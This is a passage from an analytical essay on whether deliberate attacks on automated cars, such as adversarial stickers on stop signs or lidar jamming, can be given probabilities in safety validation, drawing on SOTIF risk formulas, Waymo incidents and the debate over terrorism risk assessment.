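Betschinske and colleagues list three conditions for using a Poisson distribution: events must occur at a constant average rate per distance or time driven, one event must not make another more or less likely, and simultaneous events must be impossible or negligibly rare. *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (De Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues, 2021) makes the same assumptions about how often a car meets a given kind of scenario.

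These conditions are reasonable for many natural triggers. A branch that hides a stop sign in one town does not make hidden signs more likely elsewhere. Low sun is more common in some seasons, but its frequency averages out over a year of driving.

Statisticians who work on vehicle safety know that the conditions hold only roughly. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a constant failure rate requires a finalised vehicle in unchanging environmental conditions, but manufacturers typically update their cars during road testing. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) assume that each decision the software makes is an independent sample from a stable mix of situations. They call this assumption "only approximate, at best", because successive decisions by the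 same car are often connected.

For natural triggers, engineers can check how much a modest departure from the assumptions would change the result. An attacker can cause a much larger departure, as a formula from Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, helps to explain. They define the probability of failure per scenario as

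θ = ∫ I(x) × Op(x) dx

Here x is one fully specified scenario. I(x) is 1 if the car fails in it and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) describes how often the scenario occurs in operation. The integral adds up the frequencies of all the scenarios in which the car fails. A car can fail in many scenarios and still have a very low θ if each is rare.

Zhao and colleagues mention a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure on average once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing such faults may do little for reliability in ordinary use, so it can make sense to fix more frequent ones instead. That reasoning depends on Op(x) staying the same. An attacker who finds a scenario in which the car already fails can make that scenario common without changing I(x), so that a 5,000-year fault causes failures every day at one junction.

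### How an attacker changes each term

Even without attackers, some terms in the longer formula are hard to estimate. *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, 2023) marks which sources of evidence can supply each term, using brackets where the answer comes with a reservation.

| Probability of | Traffic data | Proving ground | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger | No | No | No |
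| Hazardous behaviour, given the trigger | No | Yes | Yes |
| A hazardous event, given the behaviour | Yes | No, with reservations | No, with reservations |
| Harm, given the event | Yes, with reservations | Yes | Yes |
| A given severity, given the harm | Yes, with reservations | Yes | Yes |

None of the three sources gives the probability of the trigger. De Gelder and colleagues are more optimistic about estimating how often scenarios occur. In recorded driving data, they label activities such as braking or changing lanes, search for the combination that defines a scenario, and count how often it appears per hour. A scenario can include a triggering condition such as heavy rain or a dirty sensor. They add that such conditions are typically rare, so their effect on safety may be unknown.

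With enough recordings, counting should still work for estimating how often it rains, but not how often people place stickers, because that depends on what they decide to do. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) describes how analysts rate the feasibility of an attack from very low to high under ISO/SAE 21434. This rating isn't a number of attacks per hour, so a security analysis doesn't supply the missing frequency either.

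The probability of hazardous behaviour given the trigger is easier to estimate. Engineers can put a sticker on a sign at a proving ground and drive past it as often as they like. But the result applies only to that sticker and that software, and an attacker can try several patterns and keep the most effective one.

Exposure is the easiest term for an attacker to change, by choosing where to put the sticker. In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) objected to treating exposure as a fixed input, partly because the frequency of conditions such as snow or pedestrians crossing depends on the time and place. They would prefer cars to use figures for their current surroundings. Local figures would help with snow, but they would not protect a car from an attacker who chose a junction for its heavy traffic.

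An attacker may also be able to bring the cars to the trigger. Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered*, reports that a prankster got 50 people to order driverless Waymo taxis to the same dead-end street in San Francisco at the same time. The cars accumulated there, and the company disabled rides until the next morning. The prank did not involve a perception failure, but the same method can send cars past a particular sign, and no traffic survey would have predicted how many would be there.

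An attacker can also change the probability that nobody prevents the harm, by choosing a junction where a wall hides the crossing traffic or waiting until the road is wet. Because an automated vehicle may have no driver, Putze and colleagues suggest counting the driving system itself as able to control a situation. This makes sense if one part of the system fails and another can still brake. But if jamming the lidar keeps the car from detecting a pedestrian, and its emergency braking relies on the same lidar, the attack also removes the means of recovery.

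Putze and colleagues criticise ISO's formula for leaving out conditions, and this omission matters more for attacks than for ordinary triggers. An engineer may know that people avoid a collision in 90% of naturally arising dangerous situations on average, but the formula requires the figure for situations that begin with the particular attack. The engineer also needs a severity estimate specific to that attack, because a collision where the crossing traffic travels at 80 km/h will usually injure people more seriously than one in a residential street.

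These changes also undo the saving in test hours. If someone is crossing in 50% of cases instead of 1%, the tolerable rate in the earlier example falls from one stop sign in 10,000 hours to one in 500,000. The validation target rises from 30,000 hours to about 1.5 million, even though the car has not changed.

### Many cars failing at the same place

A natural trigger can also affect many cars at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog of requests built up, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco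 power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo had found the confirmation procedure effective in smaller outages. The trouble came when many cars needed help at once, since each request lengthened the wait for the next car. An estimate based on how often one car gets stuck at a dark signal would have missed this, because it treats the cars as independent.

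A sticker on a stop sign makes failures dependent in a simpler way, because cars with the same software tend to respond to it alike. If the first ten cars fail to stop, the eleventh probably will too, whereas a Poisson model assumes that failures are independent.

This dependence can make a validation test almost useless. Suppose a test fleet drives the same streets every day, and a sticker there would cause 160 missed signs before someone removed it. Suppose also that all missed signs come from such stickers and average one per 10,000 hours over the long run. A sticker would then appear on average once every 1.6 million test hours. The 30,000-hour test would find no missed signs about 98% of the time, whereas under the Poisson model a fleet at the limit has only a 5% chance of passing.

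| True average rate of missed signs | Chance of passing if misses are independent | Chance of passing if misses come in groups of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours (the limit) | 5% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 hours (ten times the limit) | Practically zero | 83% |
| 1 in 100 hours (a hundred times the limit) | Practically zero | 15% |

The fleet would have to drive about 4.8 million hours to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one sticker when the average is at the limit. Spreading the test cars over many cities would help because they would be less likely to pass the same sign.

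Engineers may overlook the grouping even when their data contain it. Salako and Muhammad find that when a log records that software failed, but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm, engineers can draw dangerously optimistic conclusions from it even if they try to use it cautiously. A log of missed stop signs that omits their locations has a similar weakness, because engineers cannot tell from it whether 160 failures happened at one sign or across a country.

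### Rates that change when people learn something

Attack rates can change within days. In July 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel posted a video showing how to immobilise an empty driverless taxi by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet. The group timed its "Week of Cone" campaign to precede a vote on whether Waymo and Cruise could expand in San Francisco. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reports that the video spread widely and that people kept sharing it elsewhere after it disappeared from TikTok.

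Cruise said the pranksters had little effect on its fleet, and Taylor gives no count of incidents, so the case does not establish how far the rate rose. It still illustrates why an average from earlier months would have been a poor forecast. The cones were already everywhere and the cars were the same as the week before, but many people now knew what to do, and some had a political reason to do it that week.

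Natural conditions also vary, but not in response to the vehicle. The frequency of snow, for example, does not depend on published research about how snow affects lidar. Publishing a sticker attack, however, can make the attack easier for everyone at once. A successful attack may also encourage others to copy it, making further attacks more likely and violating the assumption that events are independent.

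The manufacturer can change the rate too. After the power cut, Waymo began a fleet-wide update that gives its cars more information about outages. An update that defeats a known sticker could reduce the attack's success rate to zero in every car within days, and a new pattern could raise it again. Zhao and colleagues accept a constant rate as a useful approximation in practice, even though software updates and changing environments can invalidate it. With an attacker, the software and the environment change in response to each other, so there may be no stable rate to approximate.

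### What test drives leave out

Betschinske and colleagues stress that test hours count as evidence only if the test cars encounter all relevant conditions as often as customers' cars will. A test fleet that never encounters an adversarial sticker meets this requirement only if customers' cars will never encounter one either.

Validation tests are unlikely to be representative of attacks, because a manufacturer does most of them before release, when outsiders have little access to the finished perception model. An attacker who needs to try out patterns on the car can start once it goes on sale, so the attacks that matter most may not exist yet during validation.

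Thirty thousand hours without a failure are still good evidence about branches, glare and dirty signs, if the routes include enough of them, but not about stickers placed by an attacker. Even without attackers, it is an open question whether a result from one set of conditions holds under another. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) reviews earlier work on performance targets under ISO 21448 and finds none that examines whether a target met under one condition is also met under another.

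### A stop sign in numbers

An example with illustrative figures can show how much the attacker's choices matter. In the natural case, the figures are the same as before. Each car runs a stop sign by mistake once in 10,000 hours, and each of the fleet's 10,000 cars drives ten hours a day, for a daily total of 100,000 hours. In the adversarial case, someone puts a sticker on a stop sign at a busy junction that cars from the fleet pass 200 times a day.

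| Step | Natural misses, whole fleet | Expected per day | One sticker | Expected per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car drives through the stop sign | 100,000 hours × 0.0001 | 10 | 200 passes × 0.8 | 160 |
| Someone is crossing | × 0.01 | 0.1 | × 0.5 | 80 |
| Nobody prevents a collision | × 0.1 | 0.01 | × 0.1 | 8 |
| The harm is severe | × 0.1 | 0.001 | × 0.1 | 0.8 |

The natural misses cause one severe harm per 100 million hours, or about one every 1,000 days for this fleet. The sticker causes 0.8 severe harms a day, 800 times as many as all the natural misses.

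The number of stop signs that the cars run accounts for only a factor of 16, and the choice of a busy junction accounts for the other factor of 50. An engineer who knew exactly how many signs the sticker would hide, but used the ordinary figure for exposure, would still underestimate the harm by a factor of 50. The example leaves control and severity at their natural values. If an obstructed view of the crossing road doubled the probability that nobody prevents a collision, the result would double to 1.6 a day.

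The success rate of 0.8 is the most doubtful figure, because it refers to cars driving through the sign, and in tests on commercial cars most stickers did not even hide the sign from the car's display. With the other figures fixed, the expected number of severe harms equals the success rate times the number of days the sticker stays up.

| Share of passes in which the car runs the sign | Sticker up for 1 hour | 1 day | 7 days | 30 days |
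|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.03 | 0.8 | 5.6 | 24 |
| 10% | 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 3 |
| 1% | 0.0004 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.3 |
| 0.1% | 0.00004 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.03 |

The bottom row also equals the number of natural misses across the whole fleet over the same period. A sticker at this junction therefore causes more misses while it is up than the whole fleet has naturally, unless it works in fewer than one pass in 1,000. This is true however long the sticker stays up.

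The harm depends on where the sticker is. At a quiet junction with 20 passes a day and someone crossing on only 1% of them, a sticker with an 80% success rate would cause 0.0016 severe harms a day. That is still more than natural misses cause across the rest of the fleet, but a sticker with a success rate below 50% would cause fewer.

The largest totals in the table are not realistic forecasts. A sticker that works 80% of the time would cause eight collisions a day, so nobody would leave it up for a month. Suppose instead that the operator withdraws its cars after the first collision, which would happen after about three hours on average. Since one collision in ten is severe, the sticker would cause an average of 0.1 severe harms. This average is the same for any success rate, provided a collision happens before someone removes the sticker for another reason. Natural misses across the whole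 fleet would take 100 days to cause the same number of severe harms.

Responding quickly therefore limits the damage from each sticker much more than moderately reducing its success rate does. But the operator has to notice that the collision was not an ordinary accident, and an attacker can put up another sticker elsewhere.

### Whether rare attacks disappear in the average

A manufacturer could reply that this example covers only a day when an attack happens. Acceptance criteria usually concern average risk over a whole fleet, and if attacks are rare, they might add very little to that average.

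The arithmetic can support this reply. A fleet of a million cars with the same habits would drive 3.65 billion hours a year, and its natural misses would cause 36.5 severe harms. One sticker that causes 0.1 severe harms before the operator reacts would raise that total by about 0.3%. That increase would be too small to detect in accident statistics, and a few stickers would not change whether the fleet is safer overall than human drivers.

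For the fleet of 10,000 cars, natural misses cause 0.365 severe harms a year, and one sticker would add more than a quarter to that. Four stickers a year would more than double it. The fleet of a million cars would need about one sticker a day for the same effect. The reply therefore depends on the number of attacks, which can't be estimated from driving data. There may be another way to estimate it, but a manufacturer that relies on attacks being rare has to give reasons for believing that they are.

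A manufacturer also cannot keep attacks out of the average by classifying them as a different kind of event. Warg and colleagues propose a risk budget that sets a strict limit on how often each class of consequence, such as severe injury, may occur. They sort incidents into types by features such as who is involved and the collision speed, and every possible incident must fit one of the types. A collision with a pedestrian at 40 km/h counts against the same budget whether glare or a sticker caused it.

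The budget still concerns frequencies across all driving, so it does not protect the people at one junction. Betschinske and colleagues distinguish macroscopic risk, the average risk a system poses to society, from microscopic risk, the risk it poses in a single scene or scenario. In the example, the chance of severe harm is one in 250 each time a car from the fleet passes the sticker. Safe driving elsewhere does not reduce that risk for someone who crosses at the junction every morning.

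A low fleet average also cannot satisfy ISO's separate rule that no known scenario may pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users. Once researchers have demonstrated a sticker that makes a particular car run a stop sign, the weakness is known, even if a manufacturer could argue that the exclusion of cybersecurity threats puts hostile stickers outside this rule. More safe kilometres elsewhere do not reduce the risk at a sign with that sticker.

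## Whether attacks can be given a probability

The simplest way to account for attacks is to keep the SOTIF risk formula and add an attack rate, such as one adversarial sticker per city per year, to the rates for glare and dirty signs. Risk analysts in the United States debated doing the same for terrorism between 2008 and 2011. Most of their arguments also apply to an attacker who chooses which road sign and sensor to target, and at what hour.

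### Decisions treated as chance

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finished assessing the risk from 28 pathogens that terrorists might release. Its analysts used an event tree, which divides an attack into steps such as choosing a target and obtaining a pathogen. Dozens of experts supplied probabilities for the steps, and the analysts multiplied them along each path, much as engineers do for failures in a nuclear reactor.

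DHS then asked the National Research Council to review the work. In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008), the review committee objected that the analysts had modelled terrorists' deliberate decisions as random events. The analysts gave each decision a probability that did not depend on how much damage would follow, although attackers choose targets largely for the damage they expect to cause.

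The stop sign calculation has the same weakness if an engineer adds a rate for stickers but keeps the average chance that someone is crossing.

In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five members of the committee (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) imagined applying the DHS method to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have assigned a small probability to the World Trade Center as the target and another to airliners as the weapon. Multiplying these probabilities together, and then by the number of deaths, would have made the risk look insignificant.

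Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will attack automated cars in a city this year, and the attacker can choose among 1,000 junctions, 24 hours of the day and three kinds of sensor, which makes 72,000 combinations. If all are equally likely, each has a chance of one in 720,000 and looks too unlikely to analyse. But if the attacker searches for the worst combination and uses it, that combination has the full 10% chance.

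The illustration is a little unfair to event trees. Each combination can properly have a small probability, because a complete tree adds them up and the total is still 10%. Spreading the probability evenly is an error because it replaces the harm at the junction an attacker would choose with the harm at an average junction. It is also an error to dismiss the combinations one by one, which is easy to do with a list of 72,000.

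### The defence of attack probabilities

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, replied to the committee. They defended a formula that was already common in homeland security:

risk = P(attack) × P(success | attack) × consequence

Ezell and colleagues treat every probability as a degree of belief, conditional on what the analyst knows at the time. An analyst can therefore assign one to a single decision that has no long-run frequency. In this respect they see "no fundamental difference" between a terrorist attack and a natural hazard.

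They also argue that refusing to use numbers has drawbacks. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, of the board that produced the estimate, had in mind odds of 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, but the State Department took the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked his colleagues on the board, their odds ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20. A safety case that calls sticker attacks "unlikely" could conceal the same disagreement. The example also shows how far experts with the same information can differ, which is a problem for anyone who needs a single number.

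Ezell and colleagues respond to the committee's main objection, that attackers adapt, by proposing to estimate a baseline under present defences and revise it after any change. They advise reporting both figures, because analysts can rarely tell whether an attacker has noticed a new defence. For a carmaker, the baseline would be conditional on the current software, the attacks published so far and the number of cars on the road. Such an estimate could help a security team decide what to work on this year. It's a poor basis for a validation target, which has to support a claim about years of driving, because a more effective adversarial sticker could make the estimate obsolete within a week.

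Ezell and colleagues concede that absolute probabilities are very hard to get from experts, but consider comparisons easier. An engineer who has no idea how many attacks to expect may still be confident that sticker attacks are more likely than lidar jamming, because stickers are cheaper. The next round of the debate dealt with such comparisons.

### When the attacker responds to the estimate

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too hard, and so picks the third. Whatever order the experts choose, the attacker's response makes it wrong, because the attacks ranked as most likely never happen.

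A carmaker could produce this result by inspecting the junctions where its analysts most expect stickers. An attacker who sees the inspections can put stickers at the next junction instead.

An estimate can also be self-fulfilling. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker who has no idea what will work tries whatever the defender's analysis ranks highest, so a random ranking would predict the attack as well as an expert one. If a car's published safety report lists low evening sun as the condition in which its camera is least reliable, an attacker who cannot test the car can learn from it which sensor to target and at what time of day.

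Both examples require the attacker to see the analysis, which a carmaker can keep confidential. Confidentiality doesn't help against an attacker who waits for a good opportunity. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who acts only on a day when the chance of success is at least p. The probability of success given an attack then depends on p, which the formula doesn't include.

To see how much an attacker's patience can matter, suppose a sticker's chance of success varies with light and weather, and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100% on any given day.

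| Lowest chance the attacker accepts | Average number of days until the attack | Average chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 2 | 75% |
| 90% | 10 | 95% |
| 99% | 100 | 99.5% |

Engineers who tested the sticker on random days would measure a 50% success rate, which is right only for an attacker who doesn't care when the attack happens. Waiting for better conditions raises the success rate but makes attacks less frequent, so an analyst can't estimate the two rates separately and multiply them. The fake stop sign that Ma and colleagues tested worked much better in sunshine than at night, so an attacker could improve the odds just by waiting for sunshine.

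### An attacker who can test first

In Brown and Cox's main example, which depends on neither a leak nor a long wait, an attacker can carry out only one of two attacks, A or B, perhaps on two port cities. Both sides initially believe that A would succeed with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.6. A successful attack on an undefended city would kill a million people. The defender can protect one city heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts the deaths to 200,000 in whichever is attacked. The attacker wants only to succeed, and the defences reduce deaths but not the chance of success, so they do not affect which attack the attacker chooses.

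On these figures the attacker should choose B, and a conventional analysis tells the defender to put everything into B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. With probability 0.6 the answer is yes, and the attacker goes ahead with B. With probability 0.4 the answer is no, and the attacker turns to A, which succeeds three times in ten. The expected number of lives saved is then

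defending B only: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

splitting the defence: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

Splitting the defence is now better by 36,000 lives, although nobody's initial beliefs about A and B have changed. Brown and Cox also consider two other attackers. One learns nothing useful. The other can test both plans, uses A if both would work, and does not attack if neither would. Their assumptions give the following results for all three attackers.

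| What the attacker can learn first | Chance of attack by A / by B | Lives saved: B only / split | Expected deaths: B only / split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0% / 100% | 540,000 / 480,000 | 60,000 / 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 40% / 60% | 540,000 / 576,000 | 180,000 / 144,000 |
| Whether each will work | 30% / 42% | 378,000 / 576,000 | 342,000 / 144,000 |

An attacker can rent an automated car and test attacks on it before choosing one. Suppose the options are a sticker that hides a stop sign and a laser that jams a lidar. If the car recognizes the stickered sign every time, the attacker drops the sticker and considers the laser. A carmaker that had spent its whole budget on sign recognition, because stickers were the more likely attack, would have left the lidar unprotected.

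The example is less damaging to Ezell and colleagues than Brown and Cox suggest. The 40% and 60% in the middle row are ordinary probabilities, and a defender who knew what the attacker could test would calculate them and choose correctly. A defender who is unsure can average over the possibilities. If the choice is between the first two rows, splitting the defence is better whenever the probability that the attacker can test B exceeds 62.5%.

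In a letter to the journal, Ezell similarly argued that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot consider knowledge they don't have. This objection is more practical than logical, and it is strong for cars because a carmaker has no way of knowing who has rented its cars or what they tried.

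### Planning for a range of probabilities

Brown and Cox propose that the defender list all the attack probabilities consistent with what is known, rather than look for a single correct one. They call this list an uncertainty set. The defender then picks the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. In the table, the worst case is 342,000 deaths for defending only B and 144,000 for splitting the defence, so the defender would split. If the attacker turns out to have learned nothing, splitting leads to 60,000 more deaths than defending only B. The result therefore depends heavily on which cases the defender puts in the set.

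The National Research Council's committee had recommended modelling the attacker's choice directly. One of its proposals has three stages. The defender invests in defences that the attacker can see, the attacker chooses the most damaging attack that remains, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever is already in place. In simplified form, the defender looks for

min over d, max over a, min over m of [damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a, m)]

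where d is the defence, a the attack and m the response afterwards. The National Academies call this very conservative, since it assumes the worst attack every time. Parnell, Smith and Moxley developed a version in 2010 that adds uncertainty about whether the attack works, whether anyone detects it and how much harm it does. According to Newswise, they found that treating an adversary's decisions as chance events can change the ranking of risks and may understate them. Parnell and Brown both sat on the committee, so these criticisms come from a group of researchers who had worked together.

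For cars, the defender first makes a design decision, the attacker then chooses a sign, hour and sensor, and the defender might respond by withdrawing the fleet from a junction. The invented figures below give the expected number of severe harms from one attack, after the operator has responded, for a carmaker that can afford one of three defences.

| Defence | Sticker on a stop sign | Laser against a lidar | Worst case |
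|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Stored map of stop signs | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Backup for the lidar | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Cheaper versions of both | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

If attackers respond to the defence, the cheaper versions of both defences are best. But if 95% of attackers use stickers whatever the carmaker does, because they can't manage anything else, the map leaves about 0.013 severe harms per attack and the cheaper pair leaves about 0.040. Planning for attackers who adapt would then roughly triple the harm. In this example, the map is the better choice as long as more than half of attackers would use stickers regardless.

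So the carmaker still needs a rough idea of how attackers choose. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, describe a way to estimate this without asking experts for the probabilities directly. The analyst describes what attackers might want and believe, using probability distributions wherever this is uncertain, then simulates possible attackers and works out which action would suit each one best. The share of simulated attackers who prefer an action becomes its probability. In an example about undercover marshals on flights, the terrorists belong to one of two classes, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The classes differ in their aims and in how well they can predict the defender.

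For cars, an analyst might simulate 10,000 people with various grudges, skills and budgets. If 300 of them would use a sticker, 20 a laser, and the rest would do nothing, the analyst has a probability for each attack and, unlike with a fixed rate, can rerun the simulation to see how a change in defences affects it. But the grudges and budgets are guesses, and Rios and Rios Insua require a test of how much the results change when the least certain guesses do. The choice of which defence to buy might well stay the same in that test, but the attack rate would almost certainly vary too much to use in a validation target.

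### What the records show

Records of real attacks would be better than simulated ones, but there seems to be no confirmed case outside research of someone using an adversarial patch or a spoofed lidar signal to make a car crash on a public road.

If investigators record no attacks in T hours of driving, the Poisson model puts the attack rate below about 3/T with 95% confidence. For 100 million hours, the limit is about three attacks per 100 million hours. This limit covers only attacks that investigators would recognise. If they recognise only one in twenty, because a sticker looks like litter and a laser leaves no trace, the limit for all attacks rises to about 60 per 100 million hours. Nobody knows the real share. The limit also reflects a period when few automated cars were on the road to attack.

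People have also interfered with automated cars without using adversarial patterns. In San Francisco, activists put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis, and the cars stayed where they were. The cones were induced triggering conditions because the activists wanted the cars to fail, although a car with an object on its bonnet arguably should stay put. The campaign was well publicised, but it does not provide a rate without a count of the incidents.

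Aviation has far better records of deliberate interference with a sensor. Jamming drowns out the signals of navigation satellites, and spoofing replaces them with false ones, so that an aircraft may miscalculate its position. Such interference was once rare for airliners, but EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 events from January 2023 to September 2024, or about 57 a day. In Latvia, there have been hundreds of cases and disruption was still high in June 2026, according to BNN.LV's *GPS signāla traucējumi Latvijas gaisa telpā saglabājas augstā līmenī* (2026).

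These figures give some support to Ezell and colleagues. Intent alone does not make a frequency impossible to estimate. Where interference has become routine, an airline can count the cases and plan for the next month with reasonable confidence, even though people cause all of them.

However, these figures are hard to use. EconoTimes also mentions a workgroup's estimate of 41,000 spoofed flights in one month, which is more than the aviation organisation's total for 21 months and about 24 times its monthly average. The organisation counted recorded events, while the workgroup estimated affected flights, so both figures may be right, but an analyst who needs a single rate has to choose between them. A worldwide average is also of little use to an airline that flies mainly over the Baltic, or to one that does not fly near it.

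It is also hard to estimate the probability of an attack when the airliner is not the target. A military unit that jams satellite navigation to stop drones may affect every passenger flight in range. By the definitions used for cars, the jamming is a natural triggering condition for the airliner, because nobody meant the airliner to fail. Its frequency still depends on human decisions and can change suddenly.

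An interference rate based on earlier, quieter years would have failed when airlines most needed it. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of a US conflict-forecasting system that found the same defect in a simple model based on past values. Such a model predicts that next month will resemble this month. This is usually true, so the model could score well overall, but it "will miss every new onset and cessation of conflict".

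*Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's aircraft log the symptoms of interference and where they occurred. A carmaker's log of missed stop signs also needs to include their locations as well as their number.

Even a long record of attacks can lead a defender to choose the wrong defence. Brown and Cox invent an example in which the defender sees only the bottom row of this table.

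| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works nearly twice as often as A, both for skilled attackers and for ordinary ones. A looks four times as successful in the totals only because skilled attackers have mostly used it. If A were lidar jamming and B were stickers, a carmaker relying on the totals would strengthen its lidars, and the skilled attackers who then switched to stickers would succeed more often than before.

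### Simpler ways to cause the same harm

The best reason to expect few adversarial attacks is that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can take the sign down. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues made this argument in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). Removing or covering a sign requires no knowledge of machine learning and works on every make of car. Signs also go missing without an attacker, for example when wind blows them over, so a car has to cope with a missing sign anyway.

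Missing signs have killed people. In 1996, three young men died near Tampa, Florida, when a lorry hit their car after it went through a junction where the stop sign was down. A jury convicted three people of manslaughter for removing the sign, but an appeal court overturned the convictions. People who steal signs usually want the sign, not a crash, so missing signs mostly belong with natural triggering conditions, and a road authority can count them.

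The objection is very strong for stickers that hide signs. If missing signs are far more common than adversarial stickers, they will account for most of the risk, and the remedy for both is largely the same. A car that stops because its map shows a stop sign will stop whether the sign is stolen, overgrown or covered in an optimised pattern. A manufacturer that has shown that its car does this has little need to know how often each case occurs.

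The objection is weaker for other attacks, and it assumes that the attacker wants only a crash, no matter whose.

| Attack | Simpler means | What the attack adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker that hides a stop sign | Remove or cover the sign | Human drivers still stop, so the sticker may stay up longer and affect only certain cars |
| Poster that imitates a sign | Put up a stolen sign | People may take the poster for street art, and it need not be near a real sign |
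| Picture on a hacked billboard | Put up a sign at each site | The attacker can be in another country and use many sites at once |
| Lidar jamming | Throw something in front of the car | The attacker can be over 100 metres away and leave nothing on the road |

Deniability seems the most important of these advantages. A missing stop sign endangers everyone, so someone is likely to report it soon, and removing it is an obvious offence. A sticker that affects only one company's cars may attract no attention until one of them crashes, and even then the crash may look like the company's mistake. Someone who wanted to discredit the company would therefore have reason to use a sticker rather than remove the sign.

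Scale matters because an attacker can share a pattern as a file, and it may work on every car of the same model. However, each person who prints it still has to put it up, which is about as much work as removing a sign. AI may also reduce the skill needed to make a pattern. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, though this concerns conventional hacking. Remoteness matters less at present because most attacks on cameras require someone to place an object beside the road.

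The cones are evidence for both sides. The activists wanted to embarrass particular companies, a motive that should favour a subtle attack, but they chose the simplest object available. This suggests that people will use crude methods for as long as those work. However, crude methods also count towards the attack rate. If carmakers make their vehicles resistant to cones and missing signs, attackers would have more reason to use stickers.

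### Why ease of attack is not a frequency

A security analysis under ISO/SAE 21434 rates how feasible each attack is. These ratings cannot be converted into frequencies, for example by taking "high" to mean once a year, because they do not include how many people want to carry out the attack. They depend on matters such as the expertise, equipment and time an attacker would need. Putting a cone on a taxi was as easy in the month before the San Francisco campaign as during it, but it happened far more often during the campaign. Interference with satellite navigation over a whole region takes far more equipment than a cone, yet it happens every day.

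Feasibility does help with the other terms in the formula. Newswise reports that Parnell, Smith and Moxley reject probabilities for an attacker's decisions but still want probabilistic analysis of attackers' capabilities, the weaknesses of targets and the consequences of an attack. A carmaker can measure how often a given sticker works and estimate how much harm would follow. It can then calculate what attack rate would make the risk unacceptable, without having to estimate the actual rate. In the illustrative fleet of 10,000 cars, about four stickers a year would double the number of severe harms, and one person with a printer could put up that many in an afternoon.

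## Why scenario coverage does not extend to attacks

Scenario coverage is the share of relevant driving scenarios that testing has represented. A carmaker that can't say how many adversarial stickers to expect might argue instead that it has tested its cars in every relevant kind of situation, so any attack would resemble something they have already handled. But no carmaker can bring coverage to 100%. *SCOUT* (2025), a paper on measuring coverage, notes that exposing a driving system to every unsafe event is usually impractical.

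An argument from incomplete coverage to safety on the road needs four premises:

1. A manageable set of parameters describes the ODD.
2. The tests cover the ranges of those parameters and their combinations.
3. The car behaves alike in scenarios with similar descriptions.
4. Cars rarely meet whatever the tests left out.

These premises are reasonable for much of ordinary driving. Engineers who have seen a car stop for a stop sign at 30 and 50 km/h can expect it to stop at 40 km/h too. If a million recorded scenarios include no horse on a motorway, cars probably meet one very rarely.

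### How engineers measure coverage

Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026, *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*). A functional scenario is a description in words, such as a car cutting in from the left. A logical scenario adds parameter ranges, and a concrete scenario has a value for every parameter. The number of concrete scenarios is practically infinite, so a test programme can represent only a negligible percentage of them. Coverage metrics usually count broader categories.

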